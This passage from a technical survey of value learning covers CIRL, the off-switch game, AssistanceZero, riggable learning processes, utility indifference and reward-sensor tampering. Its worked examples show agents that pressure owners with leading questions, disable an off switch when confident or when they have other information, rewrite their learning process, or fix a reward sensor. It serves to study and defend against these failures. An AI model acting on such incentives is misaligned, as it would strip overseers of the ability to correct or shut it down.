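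The game can be turned into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. In each round the coordinator tells the robot what to do and hands the human a list with one instruction for every possible θ, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.4". The human, who knows the true θ, follows the matching instruction. Because the coordinator wrote the list, the coordinator knows what each human action reveals about θ and can update a belief about it by Bayes' rule. A planning problem in which the decision-maker can't see part of the state is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP.

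Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper states that every CIRL game has an equivalent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, in which every pair of policies has a counterpart that earns the same total reward. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can ignore the rest of the history.

The optimal pair is the best the players could do if they agreed on their policies in advance. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, designers can program a robot to follow an agreed policy, but they can't program a person. The POMDP can also be very large, because the coordinator has to choose among all possible lists. If the human has three actions and θ has six possible values, the coordinator has 3⁶ = 729 lists to choose from in every round.

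*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to avoid the lists. Each plan for the robot already specifies how it would respond to each human action, so the algorithm can work out the human's best action for each θ and discard the other lists. Malik and colleagues prove that this loses nothing. In their test game, a human and a robot prepare a meal, and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. The new method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the human's choices depend in a known way on how good each action is.

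### Human behaviour as evidence

*Stable Pointers to Value II* classes CIRL as an observation-utility design, and the robot's rule for scoring plans shows why. For each value of θ, the robot predicts the histories that could follow an action a, including what a human with that θ would do. It then adds up the rewards in each history h using the reward function for that same θ, which gives a total U_θ(h). Finally it averages over its present belief b(θ):

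V(a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Σₕ P(h | a, θ) · U_θ(h).

This is Dewey's value-learner rule, except that CIRL also specifies how to compute P₂(U | h), using Bayes' rule with the human's policy as the likelihood. The two formulas agree because b(θ) times P(h | a, θ) equals the probability of the history times the probability of θ given the history.

In the earlier example, the robot doesn't know whether its owner wants diamonds or rocks, and asking first scores 2.5. Suppose it could also overwrite its stored belief with certainty that the owner wants rocks. It would then fetch four rocks and value them at 4. But it judges this plan by its present belief, which gives only a 50 per cent chance that the owner wants rocks, so the plan scores 2 and the robot asks instead.

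The robot also has nothing to gain from manipulating the owner. Suppose it could ask in a way that pressures anyone into answering "rocks". If it scored plans by counting the items that fit the owner's answer, it would apply pressure, because it would expect 3 from doing so (it has time for three rocks after asking) and only 2.5 from an honest question. A CIRL robot expects diamond-lovers and rock-lovers alike to give in, so the forced answer is equally probable under both values of θ and leaves its belief at 50 per cent. The three rocks are then worth only 1.5. This robot can use the owner's answer only as evidence of θ, and a forced answer provides none. However, the robot has to know that pressure works. If its model of the owner is wrong, it might take the forced answer at face value.

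### The remaining motive

Everitt and colleagues state the general result in their paper on reward tampering. They call designs such as CIRL *direct learning*, because the agent tries to optimize the reward function the user intends, and treats whatever the user provides as data about it. Their Claim 4 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. The claim rests on three assumptions:

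- The data is private to the agent, so it affects the world only through what the agent does in response.
- The user's preferences do not directly affect how the world changes, so the data gives the agent no other useful information about the world.
- Rewards do not depend on the data.

Under the first and third assumptions, every path from the data to a reward runs through one of the agent's later actions. Changing the data can therefore increase reward only by helping the agent choose its actions. Under the second assumption, the agent can learn from the data only about the intended reward function.

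The general CIRL game breaks these assumptions because the human's actions both provide the data and change the world. If the human makes two paperclips, the robot learns something about θ, but the human also has two more paperclips. The robot may therefore have an incentive to influence the human's actions for their practical effects, such as getting help with a task, although it would still evaluate those effects using its belief about θ. Claim 4 applies more directly when the human only supplies information, as in a questionnaire.

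In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. This improves on both the TI-considering agent, which avoids the user, and the TI-ignoring agent, which meets the user only by chance.

Wanting more informative data can also be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. A CIRL robot would count the harm of an interrogation only if the candidate reward functions include it, so the designers still need to anticipate that harm, at least in general terms.

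The agent might also be able to alter its learning process, which is itself a program. If the robot scored its plans by what its learning program will eventually report, it could rewrite the program to report that its owner values every pebble at 100. Everitt and colleagues therefore add that the agent should optimize the predicted output of its *current* learning process. The agent then scores plans by what its present program would conclude from the evidence, so a rewritten program's reports don't affect the score. This applies to the learning process the same remedy as scoring plans with the present reward function.

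Like Dewey's value learner, such an agent may resist attempts to repair a faulty learning process. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the process, so that it has no reason to stop the designers from replacing the process. If the learning goes wrong, the designers could then switch to a process that simply outputs the reward function they have installed.

Treating the reward function as hidden brings back the drawback that Hay noticed, because the agent can't check its estimate of θ against the true value. It therefore can't learn from experience how human behaviour relates to θ, so the designers have to specify that relationship.

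### A lesson in paperclips

In the office-supplies game, the robot moves last and learns nothing afterwards, so it should act as if θ equalled m, the mean of its belief. It then values 90 paperclips at 90m, 90 staples at 90(1 − m) and 50 of each at 50. It should make 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of whichever item is worth more.

Suppose first that the human acts like the expert in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and makes two of whichever item is worth more. If the human makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is below 1/2. The mean of its belief is then 1/4, so it makes 90 staples, and the 92 staples are worth 92(1 − θ). By the same reasoning, if the human makes two paperclips, the total is 92θ. When every θ is equally likely, the more valuable item is worth 3/4 on average, so the expected total is 92 × 3/4 = 69.

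An expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, so a robot that saw one of each would conclude that θ = 1/2 and make 50 of each, for a total value of 1 + 50 = 51. A human who knows this does better by making one of each whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for example, the human loses 0.02 by making one of each instead of two staples, but the robot's output is then worth 50 instead of 45.9.

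The gain is greatest at θ = 1/2, where it is 51 − 46 = 5, and falls linearly to zero at each end of an interval 10/92 wide. The expected gain is the area of the triangle this forms, ½ × 10/92 × 5 ≈ 0.27, which raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.27. If the robot knew θ from the start, the expected total would be about 69.28, so the human's teaching recovers nearly all of the loss from the robot's ignorance. The robot's responses are still the best ones after the human starts to teach, so it has no reason to change them.

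The sums in this example are small, but it proves that an expert demonstration isn't always the best way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. In one case, the expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator trying to teach visited both rewarding places. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations did better on all three of the paper's measures.

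In one of the cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved, the human wants either soup, which needs tomatoes, or a sandwich, which doesn't. The robot begins by preparing meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the human wants a sandwich. Pairs that played the optimal CIRL policies always made the right meal, while pairs that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time. The advantage depends on the human's cooperation. When robots trained to expect teaching worked with simulated humans who chose as if they were alone, they made the right meal only about 70 per cent of the time, even if those humans made no mistakes.

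### The off switch

Uncertainty about θ also changes a robot's incentive to let a human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with a plan that is worth U to the human. The robot doesn't know U, but it has a probability for each possible value. It has three options: carry out the plan at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead (worth U) or switch it off (worth 0).

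A perfectly rational human allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, where E denotes expected value. Without the human, the best the robot can do is max(E[U], 0). The difference, Δ, measures the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

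For example, suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, a perfect human allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Δ is 4. The robot loses nothing by letting the human stop it, because the human only stops plans the robot would have rejected if it had known their value.

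Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is less than 2 once e is above 40 per cent. This threshold is the same as the robot's probability that the plan is bad. More generally, let p be the probability that the plan is worth +10, and suppose p is more than one half. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better only if e < 1 − p. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will wait only for a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If it is completely sure, it has a reason to bypass any human who might make a mistake.

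The protection therefore weakens as the robot becomes more confident that it knows what the human wants. Sometimes this is appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the protection also weakens when the robot's confidence is mistaken.

Uncertainty also gives the robot no reason to wait unless the human's decision depends on U. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 6 − 5 = 1 in the example, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment, like lightning, never has a positive reason to wait. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off, but at best this made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and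 turning itself off.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the plan with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means a more erratic human. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

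Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the plan gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. For the coin-tossing human, that loss is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the shortfall in the example. The other term is the benefit of the human's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the plan's quality.

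*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the special assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and the human's errors as unrealistic in most cases, and removes them. It shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it reduced the value the robot produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

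The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there are other sources, the robot might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In the example, waiting for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch and then find out U without losing any utility, that would be worth 6. So a robot that is uncertain about human preferences may still bypass the human if it has a more reliable way to learn those preferences.

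### From toy games to Minecraft

CIRL games, which researchers now often call *assistance games*, long remained very small, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an AI assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

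The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could build a house if it knew the plan, but it was almost useless as an assistant. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. After several adjustments, it still built only 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building.

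The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move, and in an assistance game both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore keeps AlphaZero's two network outputs, one that proposes actions and one that estimates the reward still to come, and adds two more. The first new output gives a probability for each kind of block at each location in the finished house, and the second predicts the human's next action. The search uses the predicted human actions to simulate what happens next, and scores each step by its average reward over the predicted goals, which approximates the CIRL robot's rule for scoring plans.

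In tests on new houses, a simulated human working alone completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 placements and removals. With the AssistanceZero assistant, the pair completed 80 per cent, with the human making 158 of these actions and the assistant building 27 per cent of the house. The assistant did just as well after training when its network chose actions directly, without search.

The assistant also needs a realistic simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several kinds of simulated human with the recordings. The people finished about 25 per cent of a house in three minutes. In that time, a simulated human trained with PPO to maximize reward finished 79 per cent, and one trained to imitate the recordings finished 9 per cent. The researchers chose a combination of the two, which plans ahead but stays close to the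 recorded behaviour. It finished 26 per cent.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the human removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

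This is good evidence that designers can train useful assistants for games with a vast number of possible goals. It doesn't test tampering, because the assistant could only move around and place or break blocks, and couldn't alter its own program or the points system. Training also depended on the simulator containing the true plan of every house, which the network used to learn to predict goals. No comparable record exists for human preferences in general.

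Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, a written description of a task would serve as θ, and one language model would play the user. A second model, which could read the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the user without completing the task would get a low reward, and one that was unsure of the task would have a reason to ask questions. But the judge would also be a scoring device, so training would also favour an assistant that learned to fool the judge.

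### Correction in a single move

Exact solutions are also possible when the human can reveal the goal in a single action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate this with a human and a robot building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

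Suppose the human wants A, but the robot starts with a probability of only 0.2 for A. The human puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, it expects someone who wants A to always do this and someone who wants B to do it half the time. The probability of A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third, so the robot still considers B more likely and puts its block on top. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been sure of B. The robot therefore completes the wrong shape whatever the human does. This happens whenever its initial probability for A is below one-third, however confident it is in the human's skill.

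The robot can avoid the trap by expecting the human to teach. For someone who wants B, the top and the side are equally good places to build, but a block on top is a clearer signal because nobody who wants A would put one there. A human who considers how the robot will respond will therefore prefer the top. The robot can then infer that a block at the side must mean A, however unlikely it thought A was at the start, provided it had not ruled A out. The human also gives up nothing to send this signal, whereas the office-supplies game required a small sacrifice.

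Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game whenever each goal has its own signals and using them does not reduce the reward. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The proof applies to a human who always picks the better action, however small the advantage. In the block game, the advantage of the clearer signal can become tiny if the human expects the robot to make almost no mistakes, and a real person might not notice it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculation on the two-shape game, without human players. They call the resulting robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any goal regardless of its initial belief, but that goal must be among the candidates the designers gave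 it.

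## Third view: rule out influence over which preferences are inferred

The CIRL robot gains nothing by pressuring its owner, but Dewey's value learner might. If the designers choose the wrong rule P₂(U | h) for assigning probabilities to utility functions given a history, some actions will lead to easier goals than others, and the agent will prefer those actions.

Dewey answered this worry in a footnote: an agent that obeys probability theory cannot purposefully shift the probability of a utility function. The same is true of ordinary beliefs. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, seeing milk in the fridge tells you that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. Before you look, the possible findings, weighted by their probabilities, average out to what you already believe. For an action a that can lead to various observations o,

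Σₒ P(o | a) · P(U | a, o) = P(U | a).

Probability theory guarantees this equation, but the footnote also requires the right-hand side, the probability of U given that the agent takes action a, to be the same for every action. This holds if U stands for a fact that the action neither changes nor gives evidence about, such as what the owner already wants. It can fail if P₂ merely stipulates which histories go with which utility functions.

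Suppose an agent's owner wants either an easy goal or a hard one, with equal probability. The agent can achieve 10 units of the easy goal or 4 of the hard one, and pursuing one yields none of the other. If the agent doesn't ask which goal the owner wants, its best choice is the easy one, with an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Asking an honest question reveals the answer and raises the expected value to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The agent could also ask a leading question, which the owner would answer with "easy" whichever goal they want.

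If the designers have stipulated that the right goal is whatever the owner answers, the leading question is worth 10, and the agent asks it. This is consistent with the laws of probability. Under that rule, the easy goal has probability 1 if the agent asks the leading question and 0.5 if it asks the honest one. An agent that treats the answer as evidence, as the CIRL robot does, learns nothing from the leading question. That question is then worth only 5, so the agent asks the honest one.

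Both agents are uncertain about utility, and each scores plans with its current rule. The steerable agent's rule gives the maximum score to any history in which the owner says "easy" and gets the easy goal, regardless of how the agent got that answer. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing for such faults by supposing that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it would have positive expected utility, the design is unsafe, even if the agent's only job is to flag pictures of the digit 9.

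### Conservation of expected ethics

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists subtler ways for an agent to get the answers it prefers. It could choose whom to ask, or ask people when they are tired. It could also exploit the fact that people judge similar cases differently, such as diverting a train so that it kills one person versus pushing that person in front of the train.

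The paper's main example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if it should bake, and each death is worth 1 if it should kill. If the agent doesn't ask which is right, it kills, because killing has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and baking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

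A small mistake in the value learner's formula can stop the agent from asking. Suppose the agent scores every outcome using its current even mixture of values. If it asks, half the time it will bake a cake, which scores 0.5 under the mixture, and half the time it will cause three deaths, which scores 1.5. Asking therefore scores 1 on average, and not asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The correct formula scores each outcome using the probabilities that apply in that outcome, which take into account the answer the agent hears. Asking then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

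The corrected agent still fails if it can predict the answer. Suppose it knows the answer would be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids the question and kills three people. If cakes were the easier option, it would instead give up some utility to hear an answer it already knew.

Armstrong proposes a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. Let C(u) be the statement that u is the correct utility function. For every u and every action a,

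E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

The probability the agent expects to assign to each utility function later must equal the probability it assigns now, whatever it does. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must therefore value cake already. The agent can still learn from an answer it can't predict, because the possible changes in its belief average to zero.

This condition is too weak, because a statement can combine facts and values. Suppose the agent can make either three of one item or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right item, it expects to make three of the easy one, for an expected utility of 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the right item is the hard one. This statement favours neither cake nor death, so both probabilities stay at one half and the equation holds. But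 the agent would then make one of the hard item and get a utility of 1, so it avoids the source.

The paper therefore requires the same equality to hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

An agent that meets this condition already expects to have to make the hard item, so it is no worse off when it hears that it must. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

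### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem for any agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. A *learning process* is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h), based on the complete history h. Reward functions here score complete histories, so R has the same role as U in Dewey's equation.

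A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the sum

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy π. The inner sum is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of history h. The agent's choices may affect how much it learns, but they can't shift the average reward function that it expects to end up with. If they can, the process is *riggable*.

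An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition, which is that the agent must be learning a fact about its environment. Let μ be a possible environment, meaning a full specification of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. There must be a fixed rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

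The agent's actions affect what it learns about μ, but not which μ it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable because, by the ordinary rules of probability, the expected future probability of each μ equals its present probability.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. This learning rule can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

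| What the child believes | Learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since both parents reveal the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if the parents disagree, but each career stays equally likely |
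| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career |

Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that the process in the middle row is influenceable. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker's goal without knowing what the father would say, so η must assign that goal to this world with certainty. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes equally certain of the doctor's goal, so η must also assign that goal with certainty, but a fixed rule can't assign both.

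### Giving up reward by every standard

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because the parent's answer determines which function counts, and asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker function, while asking the father yields only 1 under the doctor function. But asking the father scores higher under each function, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function.

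Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if the best policy would make such a sacrifice after some relabelling of the reward functions. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others but keeps the structure of the learning rule. So if the best policy for a riggable process makes no such sacrifice, that is only because of the particular reward functions it has.

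An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to manipulate its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two goals without swapping the sides. Each goal is equally likely with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap. Conservation of expected ethics fails to prevent this, as it did with the cakes and deaths. The swap leaves the overall probability of each goal unchanged but reverses which goal follows from each result of the toss, and the stronger condition rules out that reversal.

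Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. In the example of the child with independent parents, let R_B and R_D be the banker's and doctor's reward functions. The new process assigns (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D to a world where both parents say "banker", and an equal mixture of R_B and R_D to a world where they disagree. When the mother says "banker", these two worlds are equally likely, so the average is R_B, as in the original process.

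Two processes with the same averages lead to the same optimal behaviour. So the chess agent, which deliberately loses, acts like some agent with an uninfluenceable process whose rewards depend on strange facts about how the coin would have fallen. Making a process uninfluenceable therefore prevents the agent from changing the fact it is learning about, but the designers still have to choose the right fact.

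### The child in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example in a small simulation. An agent starts one step each from a pile of money, a stethoscope and the father, and two steps from the mother. The money is worth 10 under the banker's function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits, and weights the two goals equally if it visits neither. The other agent learns what the mother would say if asked, which the researchers treat as the correct goal. Both agents learned their behaviour through Q-learning.

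| What the agents know about the parents | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Agent that learns what the mother would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers independent and equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

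In the first case, the standard agent knows the mother will say "banker", but it walks over to hear her say it before collecting the money. In the second, it knows both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them and takes the money, which is worth 5 under its even mixture of goals. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother. The experiment shows that a standard learning algorithm, given this faulty learning rule, finds the behaviour the theory predicts. It doesn't show how often designers would make this mistake, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves.

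### Indifference to a change of values

*Indifference* removes an agent's reason to influence its values by compensating it for any change. Armstrong first developed the idea for an off switch. A random event has a tiny chance of blocking the shutdown signal, and the designers adjust the agent's utility so that it values both outcomes equally. The agent has accurate beliefs about the switch but gains nothing by preventing anyone from pressing it.

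For a change of values from u to v, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

plus constants from earlier changes. Here u→v means that the change goes through, and u→u means that the random event blocks it. The formula subtracts what the agent expects to achieve by its new values and adds what it would have expected to achieve by its old ones.

Suppose a robot values diamonds and expects to collect three of them if its values stay the same, or four rocks if it comes to value rocks instead. If its values change, its expected utility is 4 − 4 + 3 = 3, the same as if they don't, so it neither seeks the change nor resists it. After the change, the −4 and +3 are constants, so the robot maximizes its utility by collecting as many rocks as it can. The 2015 paper proves that this holds in general.

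The compensation also makes the robot careless about its future values. If it smashed three of the four rocks before the change, its expected utility would still be 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, so it would smash them for any gain in diamonds, however small. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference but concedes that it may be undesirable. The robot might also neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it.

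An indifferent agent has no reason to learn what its owner wants, either. If asking takes time that it could spend collecting diamonds, it won't ask. Designers could add a preference for learning. This would upset the balance between the two outcomes, though Armstrong argues that the designers could calculate the effect precisely.

### What an uninfluenced process would have concluded

Another remedy preserves the agent's incentive to learn, but has it learn about something it can't influence. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a reward function in an envelope. If the agent has to maximize the function that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect which function that was. If it has to maximize whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write its own. If it has to maximize what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it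 can still write a function there, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a fixed default policy π. For each environment μ, the agent works out which histories π would have produced and what the original process would have learned from them:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h).

The result depends on μ and π but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the original was riggable. In the simulation, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer was the correct one. If the policy had led to the father, his answer would have been correct. The designers' choice of default policy can therefore determine what the agent values.

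Everitt and colleagues analyse the same design with their causal diagrams. Their Claim 5 distinguishes the installed reward function, which the user can update, from the counterfactual one, which would have resulted if the agent had followed the default policy. Under the same three assumptions as their claim about TI-considering agents, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the installed function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, if the default policy is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the corrected function would reward diamonds, so it gathers them.

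One advantage of this design over CIRL is that its designers don't have to specify how human behaviour depends on preferences. A counterfactual agent can learn from experience how people change its reward function. This works only if the causes of those changes are stable and operate the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. However, the calculation can require a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. For example, if the agent breaks a vase that the default policy would never have touched, and the user responds by adding a penalty for breaking vases, the agent may treat the penalty as irrelevant. Like a direct learner, it might also gather information by harmful means. A related approach, *decoupled feedback*, has people judge hypothetical situations.

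*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a looser version, in which the agent predicts changes to its values with a model that ignores any influence its actions have on those values. The model need not be accurate. The post compares this to "a sort of weird doublethink", because the agent ignores effects it could otherwise predict.

Every uninfluenceable process requires its designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" so that the agent can apply them to the world. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

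### Ruling out actions that distort the evidence

Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* restricts the agent's actions instead. The agent receives an ordinary reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. Its belief B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r in state s, allowing for any tampering with the sensor. Its belief C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. C also implies C(r | s), the probability of receiving r in state s without tampering, which is the total probability of the utility functions that assign state s the value r.

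Without a restriction, this agent is no safer than a reward maximizer. When it receives reward r in state s, it treats r as the true utility of s and rules out every utility function that assigns s a different value. The remaining functions all assign r to s, so the expected utility of s is exactly r. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent therefore values every action as an ordinary reinforcement learner would.

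In one example, a chess agent can either lose or reach a neutral position. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values losing at 1. Both value the neutral position at 0. If the agent loses and sets its sensor to report 1, it becomes certain that the second function is correct. This plan has a value of 1, so the agent prefers it to the neutral position.

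The remedy is to allow only *consistency-preserving* actions, for which the two predictions B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. If the sensor is fixed at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the agent can't fix the sensor. It can still lose with an accurate sensor, but losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

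Under this constraint, the value of an action is

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_u C(u) · u(s).

The reward no longer appears, and the agent's expected future probability for each utility function equals its current probability. The designers don't have to list the ways of tampering with the sensor, because the agent can compare the two predictions itself.

In a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, the sensor could be honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent first worked out C from B, using two states that the designers knew to be honest. Under most settings, the constraint then left it with only honest states to choose from.

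The method depends on B and C agreeing wherever the sensor is accurate. If they don't, the constraint may forbid harmless actions. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. The constraint removes the incentive to tamper but does not rule out every faulty sensor. In the neutral position, for example, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint. Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent is unlikely to disable its sensor by accident when it has nothing to gain.

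### An agent inside its own utility function

An agent might be able to steer what it learns without affecting any person or sensor. Demski describes an agent whose utility function is whatever an idealized society would settle on. The agent is *logically uncertain* about this function, meaning that the definition determines the function but the agent hasn't been able to work it out, as with a distant digit of π. No action can change such a fact, so it seems ideal to learn about.

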